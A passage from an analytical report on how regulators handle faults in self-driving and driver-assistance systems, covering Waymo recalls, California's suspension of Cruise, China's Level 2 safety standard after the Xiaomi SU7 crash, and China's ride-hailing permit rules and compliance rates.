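Recall 25E084 dealt with one cause of the behaviour, a conflict in the software between waiting for a bus and keeping out of its way. In the January incident, the car did wait at first, but then a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's 100% completion figure, like Tesla's figures, counts only installations, and Waymo could install the remedy on every car without addressing this second cause. Nobody can say how many other causes there are until investigators have reviewed each incident.

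On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

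The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year afterwards. If the agency had counted 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 50, for example, three-fifths would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.6. School holidays would account for part of such a fall, while Waymo's growing fleet would have pushed the number up. Without the real counts, an outsider can conclude that the remedy did not end the behaviour, but not how much it reduced it.

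Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging for Austin, where every bus has a camera, but less informative elsewhere, because a car that passes a bus without a camera will usually get no ticket. Schools also close for the summer, so there are fewer buses to pass. According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), the company also said it favours further discussion of recall procedures for self-driving software, which its makers can keep updating.

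### An interim remedy for flooded roads

Waymo began its next recall without a software fix. On April 20, 2026, one of its cars, carrying no passengers, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car without stopping it. On May 6, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

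As an interim remedy, Waymo gave every car new weather-related limits on the day of the incident and altered its maps to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. The cars' response to floodwater did not change, so the remedy depended on Waymo's ability to predict where roads would flood.

SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and its cars' trouble with flooded areas. The first limits had evidently been too narrow. NHTSA accepted the interim measure but told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

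Tesla could hardly have chosen to restrict Autopilot this way without resistance from owners, who had paid for the feature. Waymo loses only fares when it parks its cars during a storm, and its passengers can call another taxi.

### California suspends Cruise

Companies need permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test driverless cars in the state or offer them to the public. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet.

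On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

The first collision may have been hard to avoid, but the software caused the dragging, and Cruise's account of it became a second problem. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

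The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits on October 24, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the legal grounds, including findings that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could apply for reinstatement only after meeting the department's requirements. It could keep testing with a safety driver in the car.

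The order applied only in California, but Cruise paused its driverless service across the country two days later. In November, with the service still paused, it recalled 950 vehicles and updated the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind. Cruise later resumed testing with safety drivers in several cities, but in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

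The suspension was probably not the only reason General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition. But within three months of the crash, Cruise had lost its main market, its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff, while Waymo kept operating. Cruise's lack of candour also led to federal penalties in 2024, a $1.5 million settlement with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine.

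Cruise's driverless service never resumed, so it is unknown whether the recall remedy worked on the road. The suspension ended crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, but its effect on the total number of crashes depends on how former passengers travelled instead. A ride with a tired human driver may have been no safer.

### What a permit adds to a recall

A permit system puts more of the burden of proof on the company. To force a recall, NHTSA has to show that a vehicle has a defect. California's DMV could stop Cruise 22 days after the crash because it judged the cars unsafe, without waiting for an explanation of the software. Cruise then had to satisfy the department before it could return. The finding of misrepresentation was also a ground for suspension, so Cruise risked its whole Californian business by not being fully frank.

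California also reviews a driverless taxi service before it expands, whereas a recall begins only after something has gone wrong with cars already on the road. In November 2025 the DMV approved Waymo's expansion into areas including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then had to ask a second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

Waymo's freeway problems show the difference most clearly, because the company went through a recall and then a permit restriction. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo took its cars off freeways, wrote new software and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Waymo itself chose when to return to freeways, and it began on June 25, four days before every car had the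 update and a week before it filed the recall, according to the dates in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). That week another Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

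The department had suspended Cruise's whole permit, but it only restricted Waymo's. Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, so they keep the service, though longer trips are slower. Waymo also still has cars on the road and a reason to solve the problem, whereas Cruise had to finance its recovery with almost no income.

Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. Later in November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, with the freeway pause as the interim remedy. The California ban covers fewer cars than the recall, but Waymo can't decide on its own to resume freeway driving there. In Phoenix and Miami, Waymo paused voluntarily and can resume without approval from California's DMV, which has no authority in those cities.

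## China's driver-assistance rules after the Xiaomi crash

Most new cars in China had driver assistance before the country had a binding safety standard for it. From January to July 2025, carmakers sold 7.76 million new passenger cars with Level 2 systems, which Chinese rules call combined driver assistance, or 62.6% of the market (Li, *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone*, 2025). By 2026 the share had reached 70%, and more than 30% of new cars had navigation-assisted driving, in which the car also follows a route (Xinhua, *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). The new standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its drafts gave existing models one to two more years and set no requirements for cars that people already owned.

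### A standard begun before the crash

In 2024 China published two voluntary national standards for Level 2 systems, one for lane keeping and one for lane changing. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Research on Management System of L2 Partial Automation Regulations* that China lacked binding rules for these systems and urgently needed closer supervision. Yang, Zhu and Wen (2025) warned in *Research on the Latest Domestic and Foreign Regulations of Automobile Products* that navigation-assisted driving brought new risks because drivers disengage or misuse the feature. Both groups worked at a vehicle-testing institute in Chongqing.

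The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which approves new car models, had already asked for a mandatory standard. Work on it began in January 2024, according to the National Technical Committee of Auto Standardization's drafting notes, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). The project group held its ninth meeting on March 12 and 13, 2025, about two weeks before the crash. So the crash did not prompt the standard, though it probably made further delay harder to defend.

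### From the crash to the recall

On March 29, 2025, an SU7, an electric saloon made by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, crashed on an expressway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on, killing three people. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the deaths to a malfunction. This summary is weak evidence of the cause because software generated it within days of the crash, while local authorities were still investigating.

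On April 16 the industry ministry called in about 60 representatives of the car industry. It told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do and to stop advertising Level 2 systems as autonomous driving. Carmakers could no longer use customers to test unfinished features, and they needed approval before sending driving-related updates to cars already on the road.

Much of this rested on a notice the ministry and the market regulator issued in February, a month before the crash. A draft of that notice, *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知*, added details of a car's driver assistance and remote updates to the technical data that the ministry checks before approving a model. Carmakers must keep the cars they build consistent with that data. An update that changes how the system drives could therefore make a car differ from the version the ministry approved.

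The limits on advertising and testing affected future buyers most. Someone who bought a car in 2024 because an advertisement promised "smart driving" still had the same car, and perhaps the same idea of what it could do. The approval requirement did apply to existing cars because it let regulators block risky software updates, but it did not oblige carmakers to issue safer ones.

On September 19, 2025, less than six months after the crash, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard-version SU7s built between February 6, 2024, and August 30, 2025. Its *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025) records that Xiaomi had filed a recall plan under China's regulations on defective vehicles. Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* divides the total into 98,462 cars of two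 model codes and 18,425 of a third.

The stated defect was that, in rare and extreme situations, the highway pilot feature might not recognise, warn of or handle a hazard adequately, which made a collision more likely if the driver did not step in. The remedy was a free over-the-air update. Unlike the Autopilot recall, which was about keeping drivers attentive, Xiaomi's concerned what the car could detect and how well it responded.

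The recall covered about a third of the SU7s Xiaomi had delivered, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. It excluded the more expensive versions, which had lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance directly. A software update could improve how a standard SU7 interpreted data from its existing sensors, but it could not add lidar. The production dates show that Xiaomi kept building cars with the defect for five months after the crash.

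Xiaomi told Notebookcheck that it had issued the update as a "proactive" recall. The term is accurate in that the company filed the plan itself, but it gives little indication of how hard the regulator had pressed.

China requires approval for updates to stop carmakers from using them to hide defects or avoid liability, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025). A Chinese regulator can ask whether an update should be a recall before the carmaker sends it, whereas NHTSA could question Tesla's ordinary Autopilot update only afterward. Requiring approval can also delay a useful fix, and approval does not prove that the fix works. It is unknown whether Xiaomi's update reduced collisions, because the recall figures count affected cars and no crash rates from before and after the update are public.

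### What the standard requires

The industry ministry published the draft standard for comment on September 17, 2025, two days before the recall. It sought comment on a revised draft for one week in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026), and announced the final version on July 2.

The standard sorts systems into three classes. A basic single-lane system steers and controls speed within one lane, and a basic multi-lane system also changes lanes when the driver tells it to. Everything more capable counts as navigation-assisted driving. The standard does not cover parking systems, and separate drafts for them appeared in October 2026, according to the motoring outlet Huiyan Kanche's *2026年10月汽车行业标准法规更新一览* (2026).

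A system's class determines where it may operate. The industry ministry's September draft, *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), limits the two basic classes to motorways and urban expressways. A system that works on ordinary streets must meet the navigation class's tougher requirements and at least be able to drive straight through a junction, responding to traffic lights and stop lines. Tesla's Autopilot remedy did not limit the system to particular types of road.

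Whenever the system is on and the car is moving faster than 10 kilometres per hour, the draft requires the car to detect when the driver's hands leave the wheel and when the driver's eyes leave the road. Nobody may turn off either check while the system is running. If the driver looks away and does not look back, the car must respond by the following times. The distances assume a steady 120 kilometres per hour.

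| Latest time after the driver looks away | Response | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Prompt to look at the road | 167 metres |
| 8 seconds | Stronger prompt | 267 metres |
| 13 seconds | Warning to take control at once | 433 metres |
| 23 seconds | Car starts a manoeuvre to stop safely | 767 metres |

A driver who takes both hands off the wheel but keeps watching the road gets more time. The first prompt may come after 10 seconds, the stronger one 10 seconds later, and the stopping manoeuvre 10 seconds after that. These limits are still much tighter than those in UN R79, an older United Nations regulation on steering, which allows 15 seconds before the first prompt and does not require the car to check the driver's eyes. The Chinese draft is also stricter than UN R171, the UN's newer regulation on driver assistance, in always requiring the reminder to hold the wheel. UN R171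 lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour.

These limits would most help drivers who stop paying attention for a long time. A driver who glances at a phone for four seconds at 120 kilometres per hour travels 133 metres and may not see a prompt. Cameras also measure where the eyes point, so they can miss a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about something else.

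A driver who ignores the warnings loses the system for at least 30 minutes. The lockout follows one stopping manoeuvre, two warnings to take control immediately, or three of the stronger prompts within half an hour. It is shorter than the one-week suspension in Tesla's remedy but comes sooner, so it is more likely to affect a driver during the same trip.

Drivers would also have to complete training before using the system. Each time the car started, it would have to identify the driver through biometrics or an account login and check that they had done the training. At least every 30 days, the driver would have to confirm that they had read and understood the instructions. A relative who borrowed the car could not use the system without training unless the owner shared a password.

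The car must record data in a crash, and the driver-assistance system may not start unless the recorder works. Unlike Tesla's crash reports, the data would not be lost if the mobile connection failed. A regulator would still need mileage figures to calculate a crash rate.

Agencies test a model on a track and on public roads, and review its maker's documents. The draft lists 46 track tests and repeats 16 of them in the dark if the system works at night. The car must avoid an overturned vehicle, a child crossing at a junction and roadworks. Yicai Global notes that the roadworks test is similar to the SU7 crash. In most tests the car travels at the highest speed the system lets a driver set. Road tests last 72 hours on motorways and expressways, plus another 72 hours on other roads if the system works on both.

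Carmakers may support their documents with simulations, which the agency must then assess for credibility. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*, which covers the April 2026 version, describes the same mix of track, road and simulation tests.

The track tests cover a demanding range of situations, but the draft requires only one run of each, so a system that avoids the roadworks nine times in ten would usually pass that test. The car may also pass some tests with the help of automatic emergency braking, which every car with one of these systems must have. That is reasonable as a test of the whole car, but a pass does not show that the driver-assistance system detected the obstacle in time.

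### New models, existing models and cars already sold

China enforces the standard mainly through type approval. The Standardization Law bars companies from making, selling, importing or supplying products that do not meet a mandatory standard, and the industry ministry will not list a non-compliant model in the catalogue of vehicles that companies may build. The drafting notes proposed these dates.

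| Cars | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | From January 1, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models seeking approval after the standard starts | Everything except data recording | Everything | Everything |
| Models approved earlier and still in production | No new duty | Everything except data recording | Everything |
| Cars already sold | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty |

Reports on the April 2026 draft gave periods of 13 months for new models and 25 months for existing ones, which run from the date the standard takes effect, not from its publication. Under the September text, the periods are 12 and 24 months, because compliance is required from the 13th and 25th months, which the notes give as January 1, 2028, and January 1, 2029. For new models, the September text delays only the data recording requirement until the 13th month.

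A summary by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, gives the same dates for the September draft. Xinhua's report on the final standard confirms the January 1, 2027, start but does not mention the later stages. The evidence for the one- and two-year periods therefore comes from the drafts, although Gasgoo's account shows that the 13- and 25-month periods were still in the April version.

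Existing models get a transition period, and cars already sold are exempt. The exempt fleet will keep growing for a while, because carmakers can still sell models that the ministry approved before the standard began. In the first seven months of 2025, carmakers sold about 1.1 million cars a month with Level 2 systems. At that rate they would sell about 13 million in 2027, and many of those will be previously approved models, which can stay on the road for their whole lives without meeting the standard.

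The dates also give carmakers a reason to hurry, because a model approved in December 2026 has a year longer to meet most of the requirements than one approved in January 2027. The effect will depend largely on when a revised car still counts as the same model, which the standard covers in its own section. If small changes cost a model its extra year, a carmaker may put off improvements, as the owners of old power stations did. The extra year is worth more if a model can keep it after large changes.

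Regulators took a similar approach to a smaller feature, the blue exterior lamps that some cars use to signal that driver assistance is on. Since August 2026 the testing agencies have refused applications for new models with these lamps. Officials were still discussing what to do about cars already sold, according to the finance site CNFOL's *方程豹钛9、全新魏牌高山，8月工信部新车盘点，小蓝灯正式退场* (2026). Removing the lamps from those cars would be harder than adding a line to the application rules for new designs, because somebody would have to decide who pays and what happens if owners do nothing.

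### What could reach older cars

The standard does not require retrofits, but the recall power covers cars already on the road. In August 2026, Tesla and eight other carmakers recalled about 4.27 million electric cars in China because of risks from their door handles, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla, eight carmakers recall 4.27 million EVs in mainland China*. That total includes 390,435 SU7s. A recall does not require a new standard, because Chinese law treats an unreasonable danger as a defect even where no standard applies.

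A recall still requires a defect, and a 2024 car is not defective merely because it lacks something the law first required in 2028. To order updates for every older car, the ministry would probably need another legal basis, because the Standardization Law's ban covers making, selling, importing and supplying products, but not continued driving by owners. A duty to update them would concern future use, so it need not be retroactive in the sense the law forbids.

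With a software update, carmakers could shorten the delay before warnings, add the 30-minute lockout and confine basic systems to motorways and expressways in cars that already have a camera facing the driver. Software changes take an estimated three months to a year, including testing, according to the drafting notes.

A car without a cabin camera cannot detect where the driver is looking. The draft allows a car to use head position instead when the driver's eyes are not visible, but that also requires a sensor facing the driver. A software update could still make the car react sooner when the driver lets go of the wheel, lock out drivers who do so repeatedly and restrict where the system works. But many cars detect hands by sensing small forces on the steering wheel, and a driver can apply those forces while reading a message.

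The draft's rule on camera failures suggests a compromise for older cars that have no camera watching the driver's eyes. If a car's camera stops working during a trip, for example because something covers the lens, the system must not take the car out of its lane. Carmakers could apply the same restriction permanently to cars without cameras. Owners would still have lane-keeping but would lose automatic lane changes and turns, which demand more of an inattentive driver. They paid for those functions, and no published rule requires carmakers to remove them.

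### The argument over speed

Carmakers have played a large part in writing the standard. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) lists Xiaomi, Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary, BYD, Volkswagen and a Huawei affiliate among the companies that drafted it. In 2025 the committee asked 137 members of its working group for feedback and received 1,764 comments from 64 organisations. The drafting notes nevertheless record no major disagreement, so the argument over timing has mostly taken place in speeches and articles.

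Li Chuanhai, a vice-president of the Chinese carmaker Geely, made the industry's case in an article for China Daily. He wanted regulators to set a baseline and then tighten it in phases, because the technology changes quickly and drivers use it in complicated situations. A strict rule written for today's systems could become outdated or force companies to abandon designs that would have improved.

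The drafting notes also give a practical reason. If a car needs new hardware, such as a data recorder, its maker has to choose a supplier, design the part, make the tooling and test the finished car, which takes about two years. Each model also has to undergo the track and road tests. Rushing is also risky, as Waymo found when a software release caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

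Those who want faster action argue that each year of transition adds millions of cars that the standard will never cover. Sun (2026), in the People's Daily Online article *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布*, described a market in which products varied widely in ability, the limits of systems were unclear and accidents from misuse were frequent. Feng and colleagues had called for binding rules two years earlier, when fewer cars had driver assistance.

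The two-year estimate justifies the long wait for data recorders, and perhaps for cabin cameras in models that lack them. It doesn't explain why existing models should have until 2028 to adopt warning times and lockouts that many could receive as software. The committee estimated that those changes take a year at most, and carmakers had the draft in September 2025. The ministry could have set an earlier date for the software requirements than for the hardware ones, just as it separated data recording from everything else. Fewer cars sold in 2027 would then have been exempt for good.

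## Ride-hailing in China: permits for a service already everywhere

China's driver-assistance standard does not apply to cars already sold, but the ride-hailing rules China published in 2016 exempted nobody. From November 1 of that year, every platform, car and driver needed a permit, including the millions of drivers already carrying passengers. More than four years later, Didi, the largest platform, was still serving about 60% of its orders with an unlicensed driver, an unlicensed car or both.

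### The market in 2016

Ride-hailing grew quickly in China partly because taxis were scarce. From 2004 the central government told cities to strictly control the number of taxis, so fleets could no longer grow with demand, according to the *Handbook on transport and urban transformation in China* (2020). China had 1.40 million taxis in late 2016, only 11% more than in 2011.

Didi started by connecting passengers with taxis and then added private cars. In August 2016, days after the government published its ride-hailing rules, Didi agreed to buy its main rival, Uber's Chinese business. Goh and Sun reported for Reuters that Didi's carpooling service, Hitch, launched in 2015 and, by Didi's count, ran more than a billion trips in three years.

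Most of the private cars on the apps had unclear legal status. Taxi drivers needed a permit to carry paying passengers, but private car owners could sign up on an app and start work. In January 2015 taxi drivers went on strike in Shenyang, Nanjing and other cities, partly over this competition. That month the transport ministry said private cars could not carry paying passengers through the apps, but the number doing so kept growing.

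The Ministry of Transport and six other government bodies legalised ride-hailing on July 27, 2016, but required permits for it. They did so through interim measures, the same type of rule China later used for generative AI.

### Three permits and the cities' conditions

The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Taxi Booking Business Operations* require three permits. The fines in the table are current and date from 2022.

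| Permit | Main national conditions | Fine for operating without it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Servers in mainland China, a data link to the regulator, a local office and safety procedures | 10,000–30,000 yuan |
| Vehicle | No more than seven seats, a satellite tracker that records trips, an emergency alarm | 3,000–10,000 yuan |
| Driver | Three years' driving experience, no record of violent crime, drug use or drink-driving | 200–2,000 yuan |

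A platform needs a permit from each city where it operates, although one province's approval of its online systems counts nationwide. It is responsible for the trip as a carrier, and it may not send orders to cars or drivers without permits. Each violation carries a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan, or up to 30,000 in serious cases, and a city can suspend the platform's business or revoke its permit.

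The vehicle permit places the heaviest burden on private owners, because they must register the car for commercial passenger transport. The car must leave ride-hailing after eight years, and its owner must scrap it once it has covered 600,000 kilometres. A full-time driver may accept those terms, but they make little sense for somebody who drives the family car a few evenings a week.

Cities could add their own conditions. Beijing and Shanghai required drivers to have local household registration (*hukou*), which ties a Chinese citizen to a home town, and cars to have local number plates. This excluded many migrants who were already driving for the apps. Other cities accepted a residence permit instead. Some cities set a minimum size or engine power for cars, in line with a national principle that ride-hailing should offer a better service than taxis and a different one.

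These conditions could leave a city with many licensed drivers but few licensed cars. In mid-2021 Meizhou, in Guangdong province, had 7,811 licensed ride-hailing drivers and 32 licensed cars, according to the city's statistics. An order complies only if both the driver and the car have permits, so nearly all of those drivers could work legally only by sharing cars. The gap was smaller nationally. Xinhua's *China's online car-hailing orders rise in October* (2023) reported that cities had issued 6.33 million driver permits and 2.71 million vehicle permits by October 2023.

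### A short notice period and two later deadlines

The national measures took effect 97 days after the ministries issued them and contain no transition period for existing drivers or cars. Only the cities could give them more time, and the cities were still writing their own rules. Guangzhou issued its version on November 28, 2016, so for the first four weeks after the national permits became compulsory, drivers there needed a permit whose local conditions the city had not settled.

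In practice the government allowed far longer than 97 days. After the Hitch killings in 2018, ministries ordered platforms to remove unqualified drivers and cars by the end of that year, DW reported. In September 2021 five ministries summoned Didi and ten other platforms and told them to comply by the end of 2021, according to Caixin's *China to Strengthen Oversight of Ride-Hailing Industry* (2022). The State Council published a notice of the meeting that also urged eligible drivers and car owners to apply for permits as soon as possible. In January 2022, after both deadlines had passed, fewer than half of Didi's orders complied.

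### What the compliance figures measure

The transport ministry's main statistic is the order-compliance rate, the share of orders in which both the driver and the car had permits. Under a 2022 ministry notice, cities send their permit records to a national system, and platforms send their operating data. Matching the two shows which trips were legal.

The rates differed enormously between platforms.

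| Month | Didi | Huaxiaozhu, Didi's budget app | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 39.5% | not reported | 93.4% (Ruqi) |
| July 2021 | 40.8% | 23.6% | 89.5% (Ruqi) |
| January 2022 | 45.9% | 31.6% | 93.1% (SAIC Mobility) |

The June figures come from Global Times' *China’s online ride-hailing industry records a 12.4% drop in orders in June*. Didi's July rate comes from South China Morning Post's *Didi’s ride-hailing dominance grows in China despite cybersecurity crackdown from Beijing*, and the other two July rates come from Yicai Global's *Didi’s Shares Dive as China Steps Up Oversight of Ride-Hailers*. The January figures come from Pandaily's *Chinese Online Ride-Hailing Orders See Annual Decrease of 25 Million* (2022).

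Ruqi and SAIC Mobility belong to carmakers, which can put licensed cars on the road themselves. Didi depended much more on drivers who owned their cars. Deloitte reported in 2019 that platforms had begun adding company fleets alongside drivers' private cars after the 2016 rules.

In July 2021, only a third of Didi's cars and half of its drivers met the licensing rules, according to South China Morning Post's *China targets unlicensed ride-hailing drivers and vehicles amid Didi investigation*. The share of orders that complied was higher, at 40.8%. This suggests that licensed cars took more orders on average than unlicensed ones, as one would expect of cars with full-time drivers.

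Compliance had improved by 2026, although the text of the ministry's monthly notices ranks platforms without giving their compliance rates. In September 2026, Didi ranked ninth and Huaxiaozhu last among the ten platforms with the most orders (王, 2026, *网约车监管信息交互系统9月份共收到订单信息9.81亿单*), the same places they held in May and July. In 26 of 36 major cities, more than 80% of orders complied, up from 15 cities in January 2022.

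Given those city figures, Didi's own rate has probably risen well above 46%. If a platform takes 70% of the orders in a city where 80% of all orders comply, at least 71% of its orders must comply, even if every order on the other platforms does. This is only an illustration, because Didi's current share of each city is not public, but a dominant company's rate can't stay far below the average in most large cities.

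Progress has nevertheless stalled. The number of cities above 80% fell from 28 in November 2025 (Jiemian, *China logs 904 million ride-hailing orders in November*) to 27 in May 2026 (gmt8press, *Ministry of Transportation*, 2026) and 25 in July (中新经纬, *截至7月底全国402家网约车平台公司取得经营许可*, 2026). Beijing came last in all three of the 2026 rankings. Its strict conditions for drivers and cars may explain that, though Shenyang and Harbin, which ranked just above it, do not have Beijing's migration pressure.

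The rate also misses some violations. Trips that a platform fails to report are left out of the calculation. If 800 of a platform's 1,000 orders are legal, its rate is 80%. If it doesn't report 100 of the illegal ones, its rate rises to 89%, though no more trips are legal than before. A licensed driver can also lend an account to somebody else. The measures forbid this, but the trip would look legal in the data.

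The permit system does not cover carpooling, which the measures leave to city governments. In theory a carpool driver is making the journey anyway and shares the cost. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that by March 2026 professional drivers were routinely taking carpool requests and genuine private owners were becoming rare. The measures forbid drivers to run a ride-hailing business under the name of carpooling, but those who do can be left out of the compliance figures. Some of the rise in those figures since 2022 could therefore reflect unlicensed drivers moving to another part of the same app.

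Aggregators are apps, such as the map service Amap, that pass a passenger's request to several ride-hailing companies. They handled 324 million of the 981 million orders in September 2026. The ministry ranks them separately from ride-hailing companies, and Didi is on both lists because it also passes orders to other companies. It came second of the seven aggregators.

The compliance rate counts permits, which are only indirect evidence of safety. The driver's permit screens out people with violent records, which is a sensible precaution, but local household registration has no obvious connection with how safely somebody drives. No published figures compare crashes or assaults per trip for licensed and unlicensed drivers, so it is unclear how much safer passengers became as compliance rose.

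### The Hitch killings

The best-known attacks on passengers took place on Hitch, a Didi service that let private car owners offer lifts to people going the same way. The permits did not cover it. Hitch drivers raped and murdered one woman in Henan province in May 2018 and another in Zhejiang three months later (TechNode, 2019). After the second killing, Didi suspended Hitch nationwide.

Suspending Hitch was a drastic step, since about 30.7 million people had used it during the seven-day Lunar New Year holiday that year, according to Didi figures in China Daily. Ministries then banned carpooling services until platforms strengthened their alarms for passengers in danger, set up 24-hour emergency teams, and gave the police real-time information about drivers and passengers. The ministries set no end date for the ban.

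Didi also removed about 306,000 drivers from its platform between August 2018 and November 2019, or roughly one in a hundred, Dai reported in the South China Morning Post. The ministries' 2018 deadline for unqualified drivers required far more removals, and half of Didi's drivers were still unlicensed in 2021.

Hitch returned in November 2019, after a suspension of about 15 months, with stricter identity checks for drivers and passengers. Didi planned a trial in seven cities, with trips limited to 50 kilometres. Women would be able to travel only until 8 pm and men until 11 pm, which put the tighter limit on the potential victims. The company said that female users' complaints of sexual harassment rose sharply at night, according to Caixin's *Didi Delays Relaunch of Controversial Hitchhiking Service in Beijing* (2019). When the trial began, in three cities, all passengers could travel only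 between 5 am and 8 pm. By March 2020 Didi had extended the hours to 11 pm in cities including Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou and tightened identity checks again, according to TechNode's *Didi has resumed late-night hours for carpooling service Hitch* (2020).

It is hard to tell whether these features made the service safer, because killings are too rare to measure their effect. If the risk before the suspension was, for example, two killings per billion trips, another 500 million trips with no changes would bring one killing on average, but there would still be a 37% chance of none. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 1.5 billion trips. The suspension itself, like Cruise's, may have moved some passengers to riskier transport, such as illegal taxis that kept no record of the driver.

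Harassment complaints are much more common, so they would give an answer sooner. Didi evidently had hourly complaint data, since it cited them to justify the curfew for women. Complaints per trip before and after the suspension are not public.

### Why enforcement stayed partial

Full enforcement would have removed a large part of the service at once. In July 2021 Didi had about 90% of the ride-hailing market, and about 59% of its orders did not comply, so its unlicensed trips alone made up roughly half of all ride-hailing in China. In 2022 ride-hailing accounted for 40.5% of all taxi trips, according to Xinhua's *China's online ride-hailing companies rise to 309* (2023). If the proportion of unlicensed trips had stayed the same, a sudden ban would have removed about a fifth of all taxi trips. Licensed drivers could have covered some of them by working longer, but passengers would have faced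 the kind of shortage that had helped the apps to grow.

Many people would also have lost income under the ban. Didi had 13 million active drivers in China in 2021, while cities had licensed only about 3.5 million drivers for all platforms. Many of Didi's drivers worked only occasionally, so fewer than 13 million depended on the work. Even so, a city that removed every unlicensed driver would have had to deal with the lost jobs, while the national ministry would have taken credit for the higher compliance rate.

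City inspectors could stop a driver much more easily than they could change how a platform assigned orders. A driver without a vehicle permit originally faced a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, which could exceed several months' earnings. But platforms had an interest in reimbursing their drivers, and if they did, the fine became a business cost and gave the driver no reason to stop working. Drivers who paid their own fines could still decide the risk was worth taking, because they had only a small chance of meeting an inspector.

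Shantou, a coastal city in Guangdong, gives an idea of the chance of a fine. According to the city's market report, its officers handled 300 cases of illegal taxi and ride-hailing operation in the first half of 2026. That is fewer than two a day, while the city's ride-hailing cars took roughly 100,000 orders a day. The report doesn't include the number of illegal trips, so the odds of a fine are unknown.

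The law let cities fine platforms for sending orders to unlicensed cars. If a city treated each order as a separate violation, 10,000 a day would cost a platform at least 50 million yuan daily. Three cities in Zhejiang province fined Didi for assigning rides to unlicensed cars and drivers, the South China Morning Post's Coco Feng reported. But Didi's national compliance rate rose by only about six percentage points between June 2021 and January 2022, so the fines and the ministries' pressure had not yet forced it to drop its unlicensed drivers.

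In March 2021 the transport ministry said it wanted to balance "development" and "regulation", but a few months later it put stronger supervision first, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s transport ministry puts more pressure on Didi with strong words*. The action that hurt Didi most came from China's internet regulator, which barred the company from registering new users in July 2021 during a cybersecurity review. The authorities were thus willing to restrict the country's dominant platform when they considered the matter urgent, but on permits they preferred meetings, deadlines and occasional fines, which kept existing drivers working.

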